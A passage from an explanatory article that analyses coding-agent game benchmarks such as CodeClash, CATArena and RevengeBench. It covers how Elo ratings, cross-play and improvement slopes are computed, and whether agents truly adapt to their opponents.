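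The average cost of each extension grew 2.2 times from the first to the last. Messy code may be part of the reason, but the later programs also had more to do and still had to pass all the earlier tests. The result suggests that revisions might also become more expensive over a long tournament, but it does not show how much of the increase came from messy code.

In LLM Skirmish, a script that GPT 5.2 wrote in round 2 won 89% of its simulated matches against the other submitted scripts, but a script it wrote in round 5, with 39 helper functions, ranked in the bottom tenth.

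### Gemini 3 Pro's collapse after round 1

In LLM Skirmish, Gemini 3 Pro did much worse once it had match results to learn from. Its round-1 scripts won 70% of their matches, the highest rate of the five models, but its scripts from rounds 2 to 5 won only 15%, the lowest rate for those rounds. The other four models all improved between the first and last rounds.

Both rates come from LLM Skirmish's matches among all submitted scripts, so stronger opponents in later rounds cannot explain the drop. The model would have done far better by resubmitting its first script each round. However, the 70% is based on only five scripts, one from each tournament.

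Gemini 3 Pro's first scripts were about a quarter as long as those by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, and they relied on simple, aggressive play, such as rushing the enemy base with cheap fighters. In later rounds, Gemini 3 Pro read more of the previous results into its context (the text a model can take into account at one time) than any other model did. The benchmark's developers suspect "context rot", in which a model performs worse as its context fills up, and suggest that the OpenCode scaffold may also have suited Gemini 3 Pro badly. A third possibility is that, in response to the results, the model replaced a simple plan that worked with a complicated one that it could not implement well.

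The developers did not test any of these explanations. They could give the model only a short summary of its results, or run it in another scaffold, and see whether the drop disappears.

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, June 2026) provides some evidence on long contexts. In this benchmark, which uses five of the CodeClash arenas, an agent watches a hidden bot play and tries to write a program that behaves the same way, over five rounds of revision. *RevengeBench* compared agents that kept their conversation from earlier rounds with agents that started each round afresh. With its history, GPT-5 closed 71.9% of the gap between its starting program and the hidden bot, compared with 67.2% without it. Three other models also did better with their history, by one to three percentage points.

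Material from past rounds is therefore not harmful in itself. But the scaffold compressed older parts of the conversation, which may have prevented the overload that the LLM Skirmish developers suspect. Also, none of the four models was a Gemini model.

### Later models

Nobody appears to have repeated CodeClash's three measurements on newer models, so it is unclear whether the rates have improved. RevengeBench is the closest comparison because it used the same scaffold and limit of 30 turns per round. Its 12 model configurations included GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

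Every model sometimes made its program worse. The final version was further from the hidden bot than an earlier version on 16% to 55% of targets, depending on the model, and stronger models had lower rates. Some of these reversals may be noise, because the opponents used for scoring changed between rounds. In one BattleSnake run, GPT-5 detected in round 4 that its last change had moved its program away from the target's behaviour.

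Models also used their turns differently. The busiest group, which included both DeepSeek v4 models and GLM-5.1, ran out of turns before submitting in 68% to 74% of rounds. Gemma 4 31B almost never ran out, but it mostly wrote code and ran very little of it. Grok 4.1 Fast submitted code that crashed at least once in 44% of its runs, and GPT-oss-120b did so in 23%. The other models did so in 0% to 8%.

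Studies of other programming work describe similar faults. In *GameXpert-Bench* (August 2026), a game development benchmark, Kimi K3 was the best open model, but its main weaknesses were missing bugs and checking its own work unreliably. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds skipped checks and repetitive searches in trajectories.

A successful result can hide such faults. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Sahoo et al., 2026) found a poor process, such as blind retries or missing verification, in 10.7% of the runs it examined that had passed their tests. Agents with similar results also work in different ways, as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in CodeClash. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (November 2026) analyzed 143,209 trajectories and found consistent differences in workflow between agents with nearly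 equal success rates.

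## How wins become ratings and improvement scores

### From games to a leaderboard

A CodeClash tournament has 15 rounds, and the agent that wins the most rounds wins the tournament. If draws leave the two agents with the same number of wins, the winner is the agent that won the most recent round that wasn't a draw.

As within a round, the margin of victory does not count. Suppose an agent wins eight rounds with 510 of the 1,000 games in each, and loses the other seven with 50 games in each. It wins the tournament, although its rival has won 10,570 of the 15,000 games. Tournaments were rarely this close. Yang and colleagues found that in most arenas one agent usually won a large majority of the rounds.

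The rounds of a tournament are not independent evidence. Yang and colleagues base their ratings on tournaments won, which avoids counting one lopsided pairing fifteen times, once for each round.

Lopsided tournaments also make losing streaks hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall, but less than a third of rounds right after a loss. For o3, the rate fell from 65% to 26%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models fail to reconsider a losing strategy, but bots that never changed could produce the same pattern. If a bot won 95% of rounds in 70% of its tournaments and 15% of rounds in the rest, it would win 71% overall. It would win only about 25% of rounds after a loss, because most of its losses would come from the tournaments where it rarely won.

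CodeClash ranks models with Elo ratings, which come from chess and put results against different opponents on one scale. If one model's rating is $d$ points above another's, its expected chance of beating it is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

Equal ratings mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

In chess, a player's rating changes after every game, so the order of the results affects it. Yang and colleagues instead calculate all the ratings at once by maximum likelihood, which means finding the ratings that make the actual results most probable. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of tournaments model $i$ won against model $j$, and $P_{ij}$ the chance of such a win under a given set of ratings. The fit maximises

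$$\log \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\log P_{ij} + w_{ji}\log P_{ji}\right].$$

If there are only two models and one wins 45 of 60 tournaments, the best fit gives it a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points. With eight models, each rating has to fit seven pairings at once, so the predictions for individual pairs are only approximate.

In the main experiment, each of the 28 pairs of models played 60 tournaments, 1,680 in all. A tournament took 75 minutes on average, so the total running time was about 2,100 hours. The ratings were as follows:

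| Model | Overall | BattleSnake | Core War | Halite | Poker | RoboCode | RobotRumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1470 | 1641 | 1408 | 1248 | 1361 | 1423 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1339 | 1199 | 1522 | 1599 | 1409 | 1293 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1357 | 1348 | 1576 | 1277 | 1338 | 1309 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1253 | 1339 | 1111 | 1233 | 1033 | 1361 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 1369 | 926 | 1185 | 1429 | 1217 | 1092 |
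| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1115 | 1043 | 1186 | 978 | 1315 | 1044 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1004 | 833 | 1170 | 824 | 886 | 1033 | 1016 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 952 | 860 | 929 | 784 | 945 | 890 | 1057 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall rating is 264 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which gives

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-264/400}} = \frac{1}{1+0.219} \approx 0.82.$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 should therefore win about 82% of its tournaments against Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged over the six arenas. This figure does not apply to single rounds or games. The chance of winning a tournament also differs greatly between arenas, with the separate arena ratings implying 97% in Core War but only 57% in RoboCode.

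The top three models have similar ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead of 29 points over GPT-5 implies a 54% chance of winning a tournament between them, and each rating has a statistical uncertainty of 17 or 18 points. To test the ranking, Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from the tournaments, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the ratings each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in 90% of the samples. In a similar test with simulated results, it came first in 84%. They also report that 98% of pairwise orderings stayed the same, but most of those pairs have ratings that are far apart, so this is only weak evidence for the order of the top models.

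These tests also keep the same six arenas, and the choice of arenas strongly affects the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads largely because of Core War. Over the other five arenas, its average rating is 1382, compared with 1432 for GPT-5, and it came fourth in poker. GPT-5 mini was second in both BattleSnake and poker but last in Core War. The overall ranking depends on giving these six games equal weight, and there is no particular reason to expect a seventh game to produce the same order.

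The leaderboard also covers only models from 2025, and it appears not to have changed since 3 November of that year. In March 2026, the project's website still ranked the same eight models. By July, Yang and colleagues had added the Bomberland, SCML (supply-chain trading) and CybORG (cyber defence) arenas to the software, but the project's front page gave no ratings for newer models.

### Why a rating cannot show absolute progress

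Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so Yang and colleagues set the average at 1200 by convention. If all eight models started writing much better bots but their results against each other stayed the same, the leaderboard would not change.

The same problem arises within a tournament. Claude Sonnet 4.5's win rate rose over the 15 rounds, while GPT-5's fell. GPT-5's bots may have become worse or improved more slowly than their rivals. The win rates fit either explanation, because one agent's win rate can rise only if another's falls.

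Ratings from different benchmarks also have no common scale. Claude Opus 4.5's rating of 1778 in LLM Skirmish comes from a different game against different models, on a scale with an average of 1500. LLM Skirmish also divides ratings by cost and reports that GPT 5.2 delivers nearly 1.7 times as much Elo per dollar as Claude Opus 4.5. This ratio is meaningless because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If the average were 0 instead of 1500, the same results and costs would favour Claude Opus 4.5.

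Comparing each bot with its predecessor may seem to solve the problem, since an agent whose new bot always beats its last one must surely be improving. But the results can form a cycle. Suppose an agent writes three versions of a bot. Version 2 beats version 1 in 80% of games, version 3 beats version 2 in 80%, and version 1 beats version 3 in 80%:

| | Against version 1 | Against version 2 | Against version 3 | Average |
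|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | – | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Version 2 | 80% | – | 20% | 50% |
| Version 3 | 20% | 80% | – | 50% |

Every revision beat the version before it, yet all three versions are equally good on average. Ratings based only on the successive matches would credit each revision with 241 Elo points. That would put version 3 482 points above version 1, with an expected win rate of 94% against it, but it actually wins 20%. Fitting ratings to all three pairings gives each version the same rating. This correctly shows no overall progress, but it also predicts that every pairing is even when none is, because a single rating per bot cannot represent a cycle.

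Core War players have long known of such a cycle. Programs that copy themselves tend to beat programs that bomb memory blindly, programs that scan for their enemy tend to beat the copiers, and the bombers tend to beat the scanners. An agent that always wrote a counter to the last winner could repeat this cycle indefinitely.

### Playing every version against every other

Cross-play can expose such a cycle by having bots from different rounds and agents play each other after the tournament. It also makes early and late bots comparable, because they face nearly the same opponents.

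In LLM Skirmish, a match between every pair of the 125 submitted scripts makes

$$\frac{125 \times 124}{2} = 7{,}750$$

simulated matches. The table compares each model's official record with the change in its scripts' win rate in cross-play.

| Model | Official matches won, out of 100 | Elo | Cross-play win rate, round 1 to round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85 | 1778 | Up 20 points |
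| GPT 5.2 | 68 | 1625 | Up 7 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39 | 1427 | Up 6 points |
| GLM 4.7 | 32 | 1372 | Up 16 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26 | 1297 | Down, from 70% in round 1 to an average of 15% in rounds 2 to 5 |

GLM 4.7 won less than a third of its official matches, but its scripts improved more than those of any other model except Claude Opus 4.5. The standings alone could not have shown this, because its opponents' scripts were changing too.

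The smaller gains may be due to chance. Each model's average for a round covers only five scripts, and script quality varied widely. Grok 4.1 Fast's scripts had win rates from 6.5% to 75%. If one model's scripts in a given round typically differ from their average by 20 points, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 13 points. Gains of 6 and 7 points would then be very weak evidence of improvement, and even a gain of 20 points would not be conclusive.

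The pool also contains only scripts by the same five models. A round-5 script may do well because the model that wrote it had studied those rivals, so its gain might not carry over to a new opponent.

Cross-play results depend on which bots are in the pool. Adding a second copy of version 1 to the three-version cycle gives version 2 two opponents that it beats easily and raises its average to 60%, while version 3's average falls to 40%. Version 1 stays at 50%. Version 2 now looks like the best of the three, although no bot has changed. Some training algorithms, such as policy-space response oracles, deal with this by calculating how much weight each past opponent should get.

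### CATArena's two scores

CATArena uses cross-play to separate an agent's initial skill from its later improvement. If $M$ agents play $N$ rounds, they produce $MN$ bots. Fu and colleagues calculate a score for every pairing of these bots. Let $a_n$ be agent $a$'s round-$n$ bot, and $w(x, y)$ the score of bot $x$ against bot $y$. In chess and Gomoku, this is the win rate, with a draw counting as half a win. Initial skill is the average score of an agent's first bot against the other agents' first bots:

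$$S_{\text{base}}(a) = \frac{\sum_{b\neq a} w(a_1, b_1)}{M-1}.$$

To measure improvement, Fu and colleagues first calculate each bot's average score against every other bot from every round, including the same agent's other versions:

$$G^n = \frac{\sum_{x\neq a_n} w(a_n, x)}{MN-1}.$$

They then fit a straight line through the agent's scores. The improvement score is the slope of that line:

$$S_{\text{evo}} = \frac{\sum_n (n-\bar n)\,G^n}{\sum_n (n-\bar n)^2},$$

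where $\bar n$ is the average round number. For four rounds, this simplifies to

$$S_{\text{evo}} = 0.3\,(G^4-G^1) + 0.1\,(G^3-G^2).$$

Suppose an agent's first bot wins 60% of its games against one rival's first bot and 40% against another's. Its $S_{\text{base}}$ is 0.50. In cross-play, the agent's four bots score 0.40, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.65. The first bot scores only 0.40 here because it now also faces stronger bots from later rounds. Then

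$$S_{\text{evo}} = 0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times (-0.05) = 0.07,$$

so the agent's bots improved by about seven percentage points per round. An agent that submitted the same bot every time would get a slope of zero, apart from chance, even if its rivals overtook it.

Fu and colleagues tested two groups of agents. The first group had six "minimal" agents, which used different models with the same basic tools. The second, commercial group had Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and the best minimal agent. The minimal agents' results in the four games are below, with $S_{\text{base}}$ first and $S_{\text{evo}}$ second.

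| Model | Chess | Bridge | Poker | Gomoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 / −0.061 | 0.79 / +0.062 | 0.58 / +0.072 | 0.88 / +0.030 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 0.00 / 0.000 | 0.00 / 0.000 | 0.01 / +0.006 | 0.23 / +0.014 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.58 / −0.214 | 0.20 / +0.013 | 0.04 / −0.011 | 0.33 / −0.046 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 / −0.158 | 0.90 / −0.083 | 0.01 / +0.024 | 0.25 / +0.156 |
| GPT-5 | 0.38 / −0.044 | 0.47 / −0.095 | 0.16 / +0.025 | 0.48 / +0.012 |
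| Qwen3-Coder | 0.58 / −0.187 | 0.65 / +0.003 | 0.20 / +0.019 | 0.85 / −0.196 |

In Gomoku, Gemini 2.5 Pro started badly and improved the most, while Qwen3-Coder started well and got much worse. Fu and colleagues conclude that initial skill and improvement are only weakly linked and that improving code is a separate ability.

The two abilities may well be separate, but the scores in the table do not establish it. Across the six agents, the correlation between $S_{\text{base}}$ and $S_{\text{evo}}$ is about −0.5 in Gomoku but +0.9 in poker, where Claude Sonnet 4 led on both. With only six agents, one unusual result can determine the correlation. Part of any negative correlation is also built into the measure, because a lucky first bot raises both $S_{\text{base}}$ and $G^1$, and a higher $G^1$ lowers $S_{\text{evo}}$.

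In the commercial group, the minimal agent had the best improvement score in Gomoku, poker and bridge. Fu and colleagues infer that commercial scaffolds mainly help with the first attempt. However, the minimal agent started with scores of 0.00, 0.07 and 0.25 in those games, so it had more room to improve than most of its rivals.

Most agents got worse at chess. Across both groups, eight of the eleven entries had negative slopes, and only Codex and Gemini CLI improved. Doubao-Seed-1.6's slope of −0.214 is a fall of 64 percentage points between the first round and the last. Cross-play shows this general decline because the later bots also played the earlier ones. The standings in each round could not have shown it, because the average win rate within a round is always 50%.

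Fu and colleagues suggest that chess was too complex for the agents to learn anything useful from their results. The agents may also have broken their programs while trying to improve them. The published crash rates cover only the first round, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from worse chess and how much from broken code.

### How far to trust the slope

Fu and colleagues chose a fitted line because it should be less sensitive to one bad round than a comparison of the first and last bots. With four rounds, the advantage is small, because the end-point difference $G^4-G^1$ still has a weight of 0.3 in the fitted slope, compared with 0.33 in the average gain per round, $(G^4-G^1)/3$.

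An agent can get a better improvement score by failing early, because its recovery counts as improvement. Suppose the second bot in the earlier example had crashed in every game and scored zero. The recovery in round 3 would have raised the slope from +0.07 to +0.125. If the fourth bot had crashed instead, the slope would have fallen to −0.125.

The main results also come from a single run of four rounds, so they have no error bars. Suppose chance alone makes each bot's score vary by about 0.15, because the same agent would write a different bot on another day. The standard error of the slope is then $0.15/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.07. Only nine of the 44 slopes in the four games are more than twice that size, and five of those are in chess. Under this assumption, the decline in chess looks real, but most of the smaller gains and losses in other games could be due to chance. Most of the improvement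 in two seven-round runs came early, which helps show the shape of the curve, but these runs do not replace repeated runs.

Some agents may also have changed models during a run. When Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-3.1 failed three times in a row because of problems with tool calls, Fu and colleagues substituted an older model from the same family. A sudden drop could therefore come from a weaker model or a bad revision.

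The pool of opponents is another source of error. Every working version of a rival's bot would beat DeepSeek-3.1's broken first chess bot, so those games can't be used to tell whether the rival improved. The more such bots in the pool, the flatter every other agent's slope becomes. But when several agents copy one successful poker bot, a revision that beats that style counts several times. The two groups of agents also had different pools, so GPT-5's Gomoku slope of +0.012 as a minimal agent is not directly comparable with Codex's +0.103, even though Codex also used GPT-5.

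Fu and colleagues considered Elo as an alternative to the average win rate but rejected it because their Elo ratings changed with the order of the matches. This problem affects ratings that are updated after each game, but not CodeClash's ratings, which are fitted to all the results at once. When every bot plays every other equally often, fitted Elo ratings and average win rates produce the same ranking. Neither method corrects for an unbalanced pool.

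### Games with more than two players

Elo is designed for two-player contests, so Yang and colleagues used TrueSkill for Core War with six programs at once. TrueSkill represents each player's skill as a bell curve whose mean is the estimated skill and whose standard deviation is the uncertainty. After each round, it adjusts the means based on the finishing order, with larger changes for more surprising results. The uncertainty shrinks as results accumulate.

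Six of the eight models played 20 such tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 28.4, ahead of o3 (27.1), Grok Code Fast 1 (25.7), GPT-5 (24.8), Gemini 2.5 Pro (23.6) and Qwen3-Coder (22.3). The order matches that in two-player Core War, except that Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-5 swapped places. Their ratings were close in both formats, so the swap could be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues describe the six-player game as far more volatile than two-player games. The winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% in two-player games, and tournament winners took 28.6% of the points, compared with 78.0%. Much of this difference comes from the number of players. If all players were equal and every round were independent, the winner would change 83% of the time with six players and 50% with two. Relative to an even share of the points, the winners of six-player tournaments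 were just as dominant, taking 1.7 times that share, compared with 1.6 times in two-player tournaments.

The same caution applies to CATArena's poker scores. An average bot wins one in six tournaments among the six first-round minimal bots, and one in twelve of the 12-player cross-play tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4's initial poker score of 0.58 is therefore about 3.5 times the average, which is more dominant than its 0.88 in Gomoku. Its slope of +0.072 is also large when the average bot scores about 0.08. Comparing slopes directly across games would wrongly suggest that agents barely improved at poker.

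### Fixed opponents and a moving field

A fixed opponent provides a more stable standard. If an agent's first bot beats a frozen program in 30% of games and its tenth bot does so in 70%, the agent has improved against that program, whatever its rivals have done. CATArena's two optimisation tasks also provide a stable standard, because the software scores each program without an opponent. In one of them, a set of algorithm problems called OIBench, Qwen3-Coder's score rose from 0.10 to 0.43 over four rounds. Its programs got better, though it may have borrowed from its rivals' solutions, which it could read.

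The drawback, as with yare.io's reference bot, is that an agent can learn its opponent's habits. It may also eventually win every game, though a longer series of opponents, such as CodeClash's ladders of human-written programs, delays this.

When rivals can also revise their code, an agent that wins half its games throughout a tournament may have made no progress, or may have improved as quickly as they did. Adding a varied set of frozen bots to the cross-play pool would help distinguish these cases. The agents should never see those bots or their matches, so that they cannot tune their code to beat them. Reusing the same bots in later tournaments could also allow comparisons with earlier results.

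## Testing whether agents adapt to their opponents

A bot that does better against a varied set of frozen programs has improved, but the improvement may have nothing to do with the opponent the bot was written to play. A change is a strategic adaptation only if the agent made it because of evidence about a particular opponent and it helps more against that opponent than against others.

Suppose a RoboCode agent loses to a fast-moving tank, edits its bot and wins the next round. The edit would be a strategic adaptation if the agent had noticed that this rival reverses direction every 20 turns and had timed its shots accordingly. But the agent could also have won without adapting strategically. It may have fixed a bug that turned the gun the wrong way, or written a generally stronger bot by aiming at where a target will be when the bullet arrives, which helps against any moving tank. Or it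 may have recalled a known strategy, since aiming ahead is standard advice for RoboCode.

An agent can adapt to its opponent by recalling a known strategy, as long as it chooses that strategy based on evidence about the opponent. For example, a Core War agent might see in the logs that its rival copies itself, and then write the kind of scanner that traditionally beats copiers.

A bot can also adapt during a match even if the agent that wrote it hasn't adapted to any opponent. In CATArena, Claude Code's second-round poker bot rated its cards with a standard formula and ignored the other players. After reading the two leading bots' code, the agent added a function that measures how aggressively the others have been betting and makes the bot play a hand up to 20% more strongly when they are passive. Fu and colleagues describe the changes as targeted responses to the leaders' strategies. But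 the function responds to whoever is at the table, so it could help just as much against bots the agent had never studied.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest control is to withhold the match logs. If an agent improves just as much without them, it did not need evidence about its opponent. If it improves less, the reason is harder to determine, because logs also reveal the agent's own bugs. A better control gives the agent logs of its bot playing a different opponent. The agent can still find its bugs and learn how the game works, but what it learns about its actual opponent is wrong.

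If researchers freeze the opponent's code, only the agent's edits can change the win rate. They could also switch the opponent without notice. A bot tuned to the old opponent should lose much of its advantage against a new one of similar strength, while a generally stronger bot should not. The most direct control is to compare the agent's gain against the opponent it studied with its gain against opponents it has never seen.

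One experiment could combine most of these. Two copies of an agent start with the same bot. One copy studies frozen opponent $A$ and produces bot $b_A$, and the other studies frozen opponent $B$ and produces $b_B$. Both bots then play both opponents. If $w(x, y)$ is the win rate of bot $x$ against $y$, the gain from adaptation is

$$\frac{[w(b_A,A)-w(b_B,A)]+[w(b_B,B)-w(b_A,B)]}{2}.$$

Suppose the original bot won 40% of games against each opponent. After revision, $b_A$ wins 70% against $A$ and 60% against $B$, while $b_B$ wins 55% against $A$ and 65% against $B$. The formula gives 10 percentage points. The average gain against the studied opponent was 27.5 points, so the remaining 17.5 points were general improvement. If $b_A$ were better than $b_B$ by the same margin against both opponents, the two brackets would cancel. The experiment would need many repetitions, because a bot can suit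 an opponent by luck, as bots in a cycle do.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment with coding agents. The closest tests are in RevengeBench and AAArena. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AAArena in October. This group is different from the Yang and colleagues who built CodeClash.

| Control | Closest experiment so far |
|---|---|
| Withhold the logs | AAArena replaced full replays with win-or-not results |
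| Supply logs about someone else | AAArena supplied replays of other players' matches |
| Freeze the opponent | RevengeBench and AAArena, among others |
| Switch the opponent without notice | No direct test; in CodeClash's ladders, a new opponent follows each victory |
| Compare studied with unseen opponents | None |

### Frozen opponents

To adapt, an agent first has to work out what its opponent does. RevengeBench shows that agents can often do this when asked to. In one BattleSnake run, GPT-5 concluded that the hidden bot avoided unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and preferred vertical moves when two routes were equally short. Across the models that Rahmani and colleagues tested, the agents' programs closed between 34% and 72% of the gap to the hidden bot's behaviour. Most CodeClash agents learned far less from their logs, perhaps because they were told to win and could choose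 whether to study their opponent.

Rahmani and colleagues then tested whether knowing an opponent helps an agent beat it. A challenger spent five rounds writing a bot to beat a frozen CodeClash bot, and saw the results after each round. It was given either no code from the opponent, an imperfect copy that an agent had reconstructed from the opponent's play, or the true source code. The challengers faced 20 opponents in four games. They were GPT-5, a smaller GPT model, GPT-oss-120b, DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Every challenger did best with the true code and worst with none.

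Seeing the opponent's true code gave GPT-5 a large advantage in the first round, but this shrank towards zero by the fifth. For DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the advantage persisted because they barely improved without the code. GPT-5 may have learned from the match results what it would otherwise have learned from the code. It may also have written a bot good enough to win even though it knew little about the opponent.

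The gains from seeing an opponent's code may not come from adaptation either. The opponents were among the strongest in their pool, so a weak model could use their code as an example of how to write a good bot. This would explain why weaker models gained more. Giving the challenger the code of a strong bot other than its opponent would test this, but Rahmani and colleagues did not include that condition.

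Challengers reportedly gained most from having the code against opponents they had beaten least often without it. For the true code, the correlations between gain and win rate without the code ranged from −0.41 to −0.81. This pattern is partly a result of how the gain is calculated. The gain is the win rate with the code minus the win rate without it, so an unlucky result without the code lowers that win rate and raises the gain.

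AAArena also uses frozen opponents, in games from an annual programming competition at Tsinghua University. The agent can test its bot against 128 chosen opponents and watch the replays. It can also submit the bot 16 times for evaluation against the whole pool of human-written programs, and its best evaluation counts. Yang, Liu and colleagues ran their control experiments with the model GLM-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on three of the games: Pacman, the tower-defence game AntWar and the unit-tactics game Miracle.

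In one experiment, the agent learned only whether it had won each test match. In another, it watched replays of matches between other players instead of its own. In every condition, it received the results of its 16 full evaluations. The table shows the final rank, where 1 is the best. The standard condition has a range because Yang, Liu and colleagues report four results under nearly identical settings.

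| Game | Full replays of its own matches | Win-or-not results only | Replays of other players' matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 1 to 4 | 11 | 1 |
| AntWar | 5 to 9 | 22 | 19 |
| Miracle | 15 to 26 | 23 | 15 |

Full replays clearly helped in Pacman and AntWar. Yang, Liu and colleagues conclude that full replays also helped in Miracle, but the result without them falls within the range of results with them. The researchers also suggest that other players' replays can help an agent get past a plateau, because GLM-5.3 ranked 15th in Miracle with those replays and 26th with its own. In another experiment, however, it also ranked 15th with its own replays.

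These results show that agents can use detailed evidence from matches, which they need to do to adapt to their opponents, but they don't show that the agents adapt. In AntWar, the agent's own replays were more useful than other players' replays. The agent could have used its own replays to study its opponents or to find its own mistakes, which other players' replays do not show. Other players' replays also contained evidence about relevant opponents, because those players were in the pool that determined the final rank. Yang, Liu and colleagues note that their scores do not measure how well a bot generalises to unseen opponents.

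GLM-5.3's progress in Dorado, a game of mining and combat, looks mostly like general improvement. It learned to track when mines were open and to avoid sending several heroes to the same mine. Its largest single gain, 148 Elo points, came from concentrating upgrades on two heroes. These changes follow from the rules of Dorado and should help against almost any opponent.

The AAArena records may already allow a fairer test. In one experiment, the software chose the agent's test opponents at random, and each full evaluation recorded the result against every program in the pool. In Miracle, the software would never have chosen about 60% of the 253 programs as test opponents. Researchers could compare the agent's gains against the opponents in its replays with its gains against the rest. Because the choice was random, a larger gain against the replayed opponents would be good evidence of adaptation.

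### When agents can read each other's code

In one CodeClash experiment, Yang and colleagues gave each agent a read-only copy of its opponent's previous-round code before each edit phase. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played ten tournaments per pair.

| Model | Rounds in which it looked at the code | Rounds won | Change from hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
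| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

GPT-5 inspected its opponent's code in about two rounds out of 15 and won the most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspected it in almost every round and did slightly worse than it had without access. Yang and colleagues conclude that frequent inspection does not necessarily help an agent win.

The CodeClash paper names the game as Core War in its main text but Halite in its appendix, and does not resolve the contradiction. The game was probably Halite, because its published ratings better fit the results. The changes in the table imply that with hidden code, GPT-5 had won 66.8% of rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28.2%. Rounds and tournaments are different measures, but the Halite ratings imply the same order, with GPT-5 winning 77% of its tournaments against the other two, Claude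 Sonnet 4.5 56% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17%. The Core War ratings imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would win about 95% and GPT-5 only 39%.

The changes in win rate are also small for an experiment of this size. Each model played 20 tournaments, and rounds within a tournament tend to have the same winner. If a model's share of rounds won has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across tournaments, the difference between two averages of 20 tournaments has a standard error of more than 9 points, which is larger than any of the three changes.

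Comparing different models also reveals little about the value of looking at an opponent's code. GPT-5 was already the strongest of the three under the hidden-code rule, and it may have looked only when it had a reason to. One look may also be enough if the opponent rarely changes its main logic. A better experiment would give the same model access in randomly chosen rounds, then compare how the bots it writes with and without access perform against the opponent's current bot. Even then, the agent could improve by copying a good idea instead of writing a specific counter, and only a test against other opponents would distinguish the two. Researchers have studied such counters more directly in systems that search for a best response to known code.

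Agents in CATArena always see their rivals' code, so Fu and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one component to measure its effect. Each agent revised its first bot once using only its own execution logs and once using the full feedback, including its rivals' code. The table gives the scores in Gomoku.

| Model | First bot | Revised with own logs only | Revised with full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
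| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that most models rely on their own logs to improve and treat their rivals' code as noise or a distraction. Their results only partly support this. With only their own logs, five of the six agents got worse at Gomoku, while on OIBench, the set of algorithm problems, three improved and three got worse. Three agents produced a better Gomoku bot with full feedback than with only their own logs, and the other three produced a worse one.

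The unrevised Gomoku bots scored highest on average. The 18 scores average 0.50, as they would if all 18 bots had played each other, so the three columns seem to be directly comparable. Scores such as GPT-5's 0.02 suggest that some revisions broke the program, which would hide any adaptation. Each revision is also a single attempt, and another might have gone quite differently.

In the two seven-round runs, in Gomoku and OIBench, the agents' rankings changed often at first and then settled. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the models' reasoning. But the settled Gomoku rankings are weak evidence that agents stopped finding counters to each other, because a bot's score averages its results against all bots from all rounds. With six agents and seven rounds, each bot has 41 opponents. A revision that raised its win rate against one of them from 50% to 100%, and changed nothing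 else, would add only 1.2 percentage points to its score.

### Changing the rules

Fu and colleagues also changed the rules of the games so that agents could not simply recall a known strategy. They banned certain moves in Gomoku, removed cards and reversed the ranking of hands in poker, and let bridge partners exchange cards. In chess, they shuffled the starting position and changed how pieces move.

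The initial rankings changed considerably. In poker, GPT-5's first-round score rose from 0.16 to 0.87, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 0.58 to 0.13. The other four minimal agents scored zero. Recalled strategies may explain some of these changes, but broken code explains much of the rest. Between 48% and 93% of those four agents' actions failed, and a failed action counts as a fold. GPT-5 did well partly because most of its opponents often folded automatically.

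Fu and colleagues report that improvement scores followed similar trends under the old and new rules. Across the two groups and four games, 24 of the 44 scores were positive under each set of rules. But the same agents did not reliably improve under both. In the 36 cases where neither score was zero, an agent's two scores had the same sign only 21 times, which is close to what chance would produce. This count excludes the "best minimal agent" entries because they may refer to different models.

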